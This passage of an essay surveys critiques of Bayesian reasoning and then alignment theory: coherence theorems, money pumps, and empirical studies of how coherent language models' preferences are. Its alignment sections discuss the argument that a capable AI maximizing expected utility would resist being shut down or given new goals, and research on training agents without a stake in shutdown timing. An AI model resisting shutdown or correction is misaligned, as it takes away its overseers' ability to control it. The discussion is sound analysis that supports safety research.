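The commenter answered that this is what happens when an adversary selects your evidence. If someone tosses a coin ten times and shows you only the heads, you will wrongly conclude that it favors heads, unless you assigned some probability to being deceived. nostalgebraist replied that this can happen without an adversary. Even if logical facts arrive in a fair order, several that point the same way will sometimes arrive together, and your confidence will swing wildly.

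He knew of one prior that avoids the dependence on order, the Eisenstat prior. It treats logical facts as random samples that happen to be consistent with one another, rather than as clues to something fixed. But mathematicians do treat them as clues, and many think P = NP is unlikely partly because so many ways it could have been true have failed. nostalgebraist concluded that there was no standard Bayesian answer yet. The independent prior certainly causes the absurd confidence, but a prior that avoided that confidence would have to include the implications the reasoner hasn't yet noticed.

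### Radical probabilism

Abram Demski came to a similar problem through logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, you might give a 10% chance to the trillionth digit of pi being a 7. Computing the digit gives you good reason to change that probability, even though you have observed nothing in the outside world and a logically omniscient reasoner would have known the answer from the start.

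Demski found that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had reached much the same view of belief change without thinking about logic at all. LessWrong's *Radical Probabilism* page describes Jeffrey's view as a newer form of Bayesianism that rejects the strong connection between conditional probabilities and updates. Demski's essay of the same name, from August 2020, breaks the orthodox view into five assumptions:

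1. A rational agent's beliefs can change over time.
2. At each moment, they obey the rules of probability.
3. They change only because the agent observes something.
4. Once the agent has observed something, it is certain of it.
5. Observing X doesn't change the probability of anything else given X.

Together these assumptions imply Bayesian updating. After you observe X, its probability is 1, so your new probability for Y equals your new probability for Y given X. By the last assumption, this equals your old probability for Y given X, which is what Bayes' rule gives. Since only observations change beliefs, you never update in any other way. Jeffrey kept the first two assumptions and rejected the rest.

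He thought it unrealistic to assume that people are always certain of what they have observed. Suppose a doctor reads the test from the earlier example in poor light and is 90% confident that it is positive. The chance of disease is 7.5% if the test is positive and 0.2% if it is negative. Jeffrey's rule averages the two, weighted by her confidence, which gives 0.9 × 7.5% + 0.1 × 0.2%, or about 6.8%. If she were certain of the result, this would be an ordinary Bayesian update.

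A Bayesian will ask where the 90% came from. Demski replies that the orthodox theory also takes its inputs, the observations, from outside. He prefers an equivalent method due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the doctor states how strongly the glimpse favors a positive result. Only 10.7% of tests are positive, so for her to be 90% confident, the glimpse must be about 75 times as likely if the result is positive as if it is negative. If the glimpse favored a positive result by only 9 to 1, she should be 52% confident that the result is positive, and the chance of disease is about 4%. In this form, Jeffrey's rule is a modest extension of Bayes' rule.

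### The bookie who knows your plans

The larger departure concerns the Dutch book for updating. Suppose a patient thinks she would have a 7.5% chance of disease given a positive test, but will in fact jump to 80% if the test is positive. Before the test, a bookie agrees to buy from her, for 7.5 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if she is ill, but only if the test is positive. This seems fair to her. If the result is positive, she buys the ticket back for 80 cents, and the bookie is 72.5 cents ahead. To profit from a negative result too, he also pays her 64.7 cents beforehand for a ticket that pays 72.5 cents if the test is negative, which is fair because she thinks a negative result 89.3% likely. He gains 7.8 cents whatever the result.

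To choose bets that guarantee a profit, the bookie has to know before the test how she will update. If she is going to move to 2% instead of overreacting, he loses 5.5 cents on the first ticket and should have sold it to her rather than bought it.

Demski agrees that if the bookie can predict her update and she can't, the bookie could take her money, but he doesn't count this as a Dutch book. Anybody can lose to a bookie with private information. A Dutch book is evidence of irrationality only because a bookie who knows no more than you do could still be sure of winning.

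Demski therefore allows almost any change of mind from one day to the next, so long as you couldn't have predicted its direction. If you have worked out in advance how you would respond to some piece of information, you should respond by Bayes' rule, or by Jeffrey's rule if you are unsure what you saw. The expected-score argument for Bayes' rule is similarly limited, because it compares plans for responding to evidence you can list in advance. Bayes' rule therefore still applies to the medical test, but changing your mind after more thought can be rational even when no Bayesian update accounts for it.

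### A coin that neither hypothesis fits

Radical probabilism also rules out some behavior that Bayes' rule permits. Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time and that it lands heads one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. The odds therefore depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which never settles. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the Bayesian will be at least 99.9% sure of one of the two false hypotheses. If she keeps tossing, she is certain to eventually become just as sure of the other one, and to keep switching between them indefinitely.

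A gambler can exploit this without knowing that the coin is fair. When the odds fall to 1:16, he pays 6 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin favors heads, and he sells it for 94 cents when the odds rise to 16:1. Then he waits and does it again. He never risks more than his first 6 cents, and his profits grow without limit. This isn't a Dutch book, because if the coin really had favored tails, he would probably have lost the 6 cents. But logical induction is designed to rule out this combination of limited risk and unlimited profit, at least for gamblers whose strategies don't take too much computation.

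The obvious Bayesian remedy is to add the hypothesis that the coin is fair. This works here, but only if somebody thinks of that hypothesis. Demski's alternative is to trust your model less when the evidence is less probable than the model led you to expect, even if you have no better model. In a Bayesian update, by contrast, the probability that one hypothesis loses has to go to another.

Demski still believes in laws of reasoning. He thinks beliefs should be coherent at each moment, shouldn't drift in a direction you can foresee, and should eventually settle. He admits he can't summarize these constraints in a neat rule. They limit reasoners but, unlike Yudkowsky's law, don't determine one correct answer for each prior and body of evidence.

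When a LessWrong reader asked *Why is Bayesianism important for rationality?*, Demski explained what he still values in it. He thinks a community devoted to clear thinking needs an overall theory of reasoning so that people trying to improve can tell whether they are succeeding. Bayesianism filled this role well partly because it applies probability to hypotheses, which frequentists refuse to do. It also gives an objective account of what to believe once the prior is fixed, and so draws a sharp line between correct and incorrect reasoning. Demski had just argued against that account, but he could see how it helped Bayesian ideas spread. He now calls his position a hybrid of Bayesianism and frequentism, and is glad he started from the Bayesian side.

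### Truth by degrees

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier taken up nostalgebraist's term in *Against strong bayesianism*. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (Ngo, 2024), he rejects the idea, which Jeffrey and Demski kept, that we should reason about propositions that are either true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and every point on a sphere is exactly the same distance from its center. But it seems ridiculous to conclude that this holds for every point on the Earth's surface, since that would mean there are no mountains. Ngo would rather judge the spherical model as a whole. It is closer to the truth than a flat model, but useless for deciding where to ski.

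A commenter replied that the size of an approximation's error is usually a distance, not a degree of truth. This seems right about the claim that the Earth is a sphere. "Sea level is between 6,350 and 6,380 kilometers from the Earth's center everywhere" is simply true, and a Bayesian can assign it a probability. The commenter added that in Jaynes's version of Bayesianism, propositions have probabilities only within a larger model, which can include what a speaker meant by "sphere".

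Ngo's other argument is harder to answer. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half the possibilities. If every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed a single usable bit about how to unify quantum physics with general relativity, he writes, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. They haven't, he argues, because most of the work is constructing models, and Bayesianism offers almost no help with that. Chapman had made the same complaint earlier, but Ngo's example also shows how much the Bayesian measure of evidence depends on assuming logical omniscience. A physicist who spends a year working out what a theory implies has gathered no bits by this measure, because a logically omniscient reasoner would have known the implications already.

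Ngo considers one way around this, Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable scheme that covers every computable model at once. He thinks it is too unlike anything a realistic agent could do to be called idealized thinking. A law-thinker could answer that an ideal doesn't have to resemble real agents, just as Carnot's engine doesn't have to resemble a car. Ngo concedes that he can't define degrees of truth even in principle. He would keep Bayesianism as a special case, for problems where we already have all the relevant hypotheses and just one of them is exactly true.

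### Calibration and the Carnot engine

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) turns Yudkowsky's favorite analogy, between Bayesian reasoning and Carnot's engine, against him. If the analogy held, no other method could match Bayesian reasoning. But we want a reasoner to approach the truth as data accumulate, and to be calibrated, so that things it calls 95% likely happen 95% of the time. Coherence alone doesn't guarantee calibration, but some non-Bayesian methods do. The post argues that if coherence is all that makes the Bayesian superior, calling Bayesian reasoning the best method is like calling the noisiest engine the best.

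The post's main example is conformal inference. In the simplest version, a forecaster has made 19 predictions, and the next case is drawn in the same way as the others. The chance that her next error will be the largest of the 20 is 1 in 20. So if she puts a margin around her next prediction as wide as her largest error so far, the resulting range will contain the true value at least 95% of the time. She needs no prior, and her predictions can come from any method.

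A Bayesian's 95% intervals are instead guaranteed to contain the truth 95% of the time on average over the cases that her prior leads her to expect. Suppose she expects some quantity to be near 0, give or take 1, and takes one measurement with an error of about the same size. If the true value is 0, her intervals will contain it 99% of the time. If it is 4, they will contain it only 11% of the time. Her prior gave a value that extreme a 1-in-16,000 chance, so by her own standards this isn't a flaw, though an engineer who needs a safe upper limit may disagree.

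The post also questions the complete class theorems, though it calls them the best argument a Bayesian has. Being undominated is no great achievement, because a procedure that ignores all the data and always answers "3" is often undominated, since no other procedure does as well when the answer is 3. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob guarantees that a Bayesian will converge on the truth, except in cases to which her prior gave zero probability. Those exceptions can be very numerous in problems with infinitely many parameters. The Bayesian with the fair coin is a small example of such an exception, since neither of her hypotheses was true.

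One commenter saw no need to choose between coherence and calibration, and suggested taking the best of both. The post's author answered that this is what Yudkowsky calls a tool view. The commenter disagreed, arguing that Bayesianism may be an imperfect approximation to a truer law that would also capture what frequentists get right. The author thought Yudkowsky's view did not allow for this, while the commenter expected Yudkowsky to accept it if someone convinced him that Bayesianism had a crucial flaw.

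The suggestion is consistent with the 2018 post's account of what a law is, and with Demski's hybrid. But Yudkowsky could tell Msr. Toolbox exactly which calculation was optimal, whereas a law that nobody has stated can't be used to judge anything. Until someone states it, a law-thinker who believes in it will choose among methods much as a toolbox-thinker does.

In *vae's Shortform*, a statistician who posts on LessWrong as vae gives a numbered summary of Yudkowsky's Bayesianism, beginning with "Think laws, not tools", and asks readers which parts they hold. The post contrasts Yudkowsky with Andrew Gelman, a leading Bayesian statistician, on regularized regression. Yudkowsky had used it to illustrate his claim that successful methods work because of their underlying Bayesian structure. Gelman's example is the lasso, a variety that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Its estimate is the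 most probable set of coefficients under a certain prior, and textbooks often explain it that way. But both that prior and the resulting posterior give each coefficient zero probability of being exactly zero. The zeros appear only because the lasso reports the peak of the posterior and discards the rest, and with many coefficients the peak is usually a poor summary of what a Bayesian should believe. Gelman finds such interpretations useful in some cases but misleading in this one, and vae agrees.

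## Ideal agents in alignment theory, 2018 to 2026

Carnot's limit applies even to engines that nobody has designed yet. If probability theory and decision theory limit reasoners in the same way, we may be able to use them to learn something about AI systems that don't exist yet. This hope motivates much of agent foundations, the search for a mathematical theory of ideal agents, or of agents embedded in the world they reason about, as groundwork for AI alignment. The research developed largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

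One such argument starts from the premise that a very capable AI won't waste resources it could use. An agent that never wastes anything, the argument goes, must act as if it were maximizing expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent will usually resist being switched off or given new goals, because either would set back its current goals. If the argument is right, we can know this about a very capable AI before anyone builds one.

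### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo doubted that such a theory exists. In September 2018 he gave the name "realism about rationality" to a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. The momentum of any object is its mass times its velocity. Fitness is as central to biology as momentum is to physics, but no biologist can write a simple formula for an organism's fitness, which depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. If intelligence is like fitness, there may be no simple theory of it and no ideal way of making decisions.

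The idea came out of a conversation about morality, in which Ngo said he could live with some contradictions in his moral preferences. A friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and accepting it. If Ngo's mind were scaled up to be far more intelligent, the friend said, the contradiction would break it. Ngo thought that a much smarter agent could still be a patchwork, and that there might be no canonical way to scale him up. His view conflicts with law-thinking as alignment researchers use it. They need the ideal to describe what minds become as they improve, and Ngo doubted that improvement leads to a single result.

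The comparison with fitness is less damaging than it looks. As one commenter pointed out, fitness has a good definition, roughly the expected number of descendants, and biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. They lack only a formula for the fitness of a particular animal. Another commenter imagined two groups of early astronomers, one convinced that planets move in circles and the other that nature is too messy for rules. The first group is wrong, but its successors find the right curve. The reply was that investors trying to learn which startups succeed do better with the second group's attitude. Neither example shows whether intelligence is more like planetary motion or startup success.

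### Does agent foundations need realism?

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, reviewed Ngo's essay and called it a straw man. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, and elsewhere wrote, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world". He studies agents because he is still confused about what words like "rationality" and "agency" describe, and he thinks safety work is fairly hopeless while that confusion lasts. He compares MIRI's researchers to biologists who notice the similarities among animals and want somebody to invent the theory of evolution.

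Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski and MIRI seemed unusually confident of three claims, citing MIRI's choice of research and writings such as Yudkowsky's on law-thinking. The claims were that we can learn more about the rationality of ideal agents, that this will help us build AI systems we understand better, and that it will happen in time to affect real systems. Shah accepted the first, partly accepted the second and rejected the third. The best argument he found for MIRI's position was realism about rationality. By analogy, he said that biologists who want to understand antidepressants should study what happens when an animal takes one, rather than evolutionary fitness, however fascinating it may be. Demski was also pessimistic about the third claim, but even more so about aligning AI without such understanding.

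The 2018 post is fair evidence of MIRI's outlook, but it doesn't support Shah's third claim. Yudkowsky argues in it that laws limit every method, and someone could believe this while expecting the useful theorems to be proved too late.

Shah worried mainly that a vague theory couldn't be built on. People build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough for those working above it to ignore its details. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can forget how the machine adds, but one who writes it in C has to remember that large numbers may overflow. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020) summarised the debate over what MIRI called "highly reliable agent designs". It described the target as two steps away, since the theory would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to inform advanced AI. David Manheim answered in the comments that what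 matters is knowing how imprecise a theory is. Economists know their model of rational agents is false, but they keep using it because they can begin to estimate how false it is. Demski's answer drew on computer security, where a good argument for safety needs only a few assumptions that are each very likely, not an accurate model of the attacker.

riceissa also separated three things the research might produce: clearer concepts, a theory precise enough to build an agent from scratch, and a theory that predicts the behavior of any agent somebody hands you. The last is what law-thinking most naturally suggests, since a law covers every reasoner. But MIRI's Rob Bensinger didn't expect to have one during the period when advanced AI is new, and Vanessa Kosoy, who does theoretical alignment research, thought it too ambitious because analyzing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. John Wentworth,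 by contrast, was working toward it and expected to find a solution. So even among researchers who favor theory, many don't expect laws of reasoning to tell them what an arbitrary AI will do.

The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* suggests that Ngo and Shah made different objections. Ngo doubted that a mathematical theory of agents exists to be discovered, while Shah doubted that having one would help align an AI.

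### Blockhead

Ngo made a more specific argument in *Against strong bayesianism*. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. Ngo's version stores the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. It would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligence for a million years, but nobody would study it to learn about advanced AI, because it does no reasoning.

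Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian has the same defect. Solomonoff induction, the scheme that covers every computable model, gives more weight to models with shorter programs. To account for new evidence, it has to run each possible universe up to the moment that evidence appears. He argues that we shouldn't expect to learn much about thinking from a different operation that happens to give the same answers in the limit.

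Ngo also invented a dialogue in which the literal-minded Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to stop learning from old evidence, since an ideal Bayesian has already absorbed it, and to stop testing her hypotheses by making predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from that. Bob, a Bayesian, tells her each time that this is silly. The walker in Yudkowsky's maze has the same problem, because taking one turn from the shortest path can leave him worse off than following the wall. Yudkowsky would agree with Bob, but Bob's good advice comes from knowing about human limits, and Alice can't work out from the ideal alone which of its features to copy.

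A commenter replied sarcastically that, by the argument about limits, we should also give up linear approximations, thermodynamics (which treats a gas as if it had infinitely many particles), and the standard way of comparing algorithms (by how their running times grow as the inputs become very large). All of these match the real case only in a limit, and all are extremely useful.

Ngo replied that he had no general rule for telling useful abstractions from useless ones. But he said that where no abstraction has yet proved itself in practice, people easily overestimate their best mathematics, because proofs are the only thing that looks like progress. Another reader noted that the known methods for multiplying matrices that are fastest in the limit are useless in practice. In the same way, a method that takes 1,000n steps beats one that takes n² steps in the limit, but is slower for every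 input smaller than 1,000.

The commenter's examples refute the general claim that we can't learn from a different kind of thing that agrees in the limit. They don't meet the demand for evidence that this particular limit is informative. The commenter pointed to the success of Bayesian methods in statistics and robotics, and to research that finds approximately Bayesian processing in the brain. Ngo answered that huge neural networks with little theory behind them often do better. The commenter replied that these networks fail when a company has only a few thousand data points. That exchange is about which tools work and has almost no bearing on Solomonoff induction.

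Ngo has since written that his position on the larger question shifted dramatically over several years. He said he now endorses something very close to what he had called rationality realism, and that we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. Believing that intelligence has laws doesn't commit him to Bayesianism, and in 2024 he thought that degrees of belief in true-or-false propositions were the wrong place to look for those laws.

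### Money pumps

The argument that a capable AI will act like a utility maximizer relies on coherence theorems about preferences. The simplest case is a money pump. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and will pay $1 to swap a drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea and $10. She swaps the tea for coffee, the coffee for cocoa, and the cocoa for tea, and now has tea again but only $7. After two more rounds she has tea and $1. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to assign tea a higher number than cocoa, cocoa a higher number than coffee, and coffee a higher number than tea.

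She can escape this pump by looking ahead. Suppose she knows that three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series. She can see that if she takes the cocoa she will then pay to go back to tea, so she stops at coffee, having spent $1 on something she prefers to tea. Cleverer sequences of offers catch many agents who look ahead, but the simple pump works only on someone who takes each offer as it comes.

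Circular preferences can also be costly when no trader exploits them. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a consumer buys one basket of goods for 11 and later, after prices have changed, a different basket for 9. If she had bought each basket on the other occasion, they would have cost 7 and 8. She spent 20 on goods she could have had for 15, so unless her tastes or needs changed between the two trips, she wasted a quarter of her money.

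The strength of Yudkowsky's 2017 argument about apples is that it identifies this sort of waste. If developers train an AI to achieve results using few resources, the argument gives a reason to expect that the training will tend to remove circular preferences wherever they waste resources. It gives no such reason where the preferences waste nothing, as with Ngo's contradictory moral preferences.

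### What the theorems leave open

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He mainly disputed completeness, the assumption that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a violin. If it valued them equally, adding $1 to the painting would make it prefer the painting. But it may still have no preference, in which case its preferences are incomplete. Thornley argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid dominated strategies.

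The agent seems open to a money pump here too, since it might swap the painting plus $1 for the violin, and then the violin for the painting alone, losing a dollar. It can avoid this with a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Having given up the painting plus $1, it refuses the painting alone and keeps the violin. An agent that started with the violin might accept the painting alone. No single ranking of the three options explains both choices, but neither agent has lost anything.

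This matters for alignment because an AI with a gap in its preferences between being shut down early and being shut down late would have no reason to give anything up to influence which happens. Thornley hopes to train agents with this kind of gap. A critic could point out that after each swap, an agent following the protective policy acts as if it had filled in one of its gaps. But it fills in the gap according to what it used to own, which is quite different from having had a utility function all along.

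One could restore a utility function by ranking whole histories instead of possessions, so that "the violin, after giving up the painting and $1" counts as a separate outcome. But Shah pointed out in 2018 that this works for any behavior. Any agent maximizes the function that assigns 1 to every history in which it does exactly what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other history. That includes a robot that only twitches and the woman who pays $9 to end up with the tea she started with.

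The theorems therefore rule out behavior only after somebody has specified what the agent cares about. Yudkowsky assumes that his agent wants more apples, and for such an agent his argument is good. But the prediction that an advanced AI will resist shutdown also depends on the assumption that its preferences will be mostly about how the world turns out, not about how it behaves along the way. That may well be true of an AI whose developers reward it for results, but it is a claim about training, and the mathematics of coherence can't establish it.

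### Measuring coherence in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent real systems are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and tested how well they could predict the choices by assigning each outcome a utility, plus some random noise. The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are circular.

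Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, which is the value expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

This is good evidence of transitivity, at least for stated preferences. It is much weaker evidence of completeness, because the prompt required the model to answer "A" or "B", and a model whose preferences did not rank two outcomes had no way to show it. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent that must answer can be decisive for other reasons.

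Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) later found more structure in the inconsistencies. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope lasts longer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Across models and tasks, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the pattern of such inconsistencies, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

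They propose that a model may contain several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time. Three rankings are enough to produce a cycle. If a model uses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did, though for Google's Gemma 4 31B one ranking was enough on everything except jokes. Some of the rankings may only reflect different mistakes rather than rival systems of values, since several models also needed more than one ranking for the populations of cities, which have a correct order.

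Even a coherent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a utility ranking to the choices of each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, saying that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the prompts preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

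The models could do better work, and when they were told how important it was to perform well, their work won 76.8% of comparisons. The sponsor also had some effect, since offering to fund something plainly harmful made the work worse than offering nothing. This result weakens an inference that the argument about shutdown needs, from "its choices fit a utility function" to "it pursues what that function ranks highly". The result covers only four kinds of writing, and an agent working for days toward a goal might behave differently.

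Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured behavior more directly, by testing whether models fail the same way each time. They gave models such as Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini each question or programming task at least 30 times. They divided the error into bias, which is how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter. They call variance's share of the total error "incoherence". It would be low in a model with the wrong goal and high in one that errs at random.

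The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures were. The effect of size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on hard ones, though the trend on hard questions was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, as if the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

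Incoherence in this sense can rise even as a model's variance falls. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but variance's share of it rises from 25% to 50%. The tasks also had clear targets, and the researchers worry that bias would come to dominate the error if developers specified the wrong target.

It is also a different property from the one in the theorems. The woman with the tea would have no variance if she traded in the same circle every time. The theorems also don't predict that any particular system is coherent. They show only that an incoherent system gives up something it could have had, and the experiment's results are consistent with that. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the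 same. An AI acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't take the same action ten times and keep the average.
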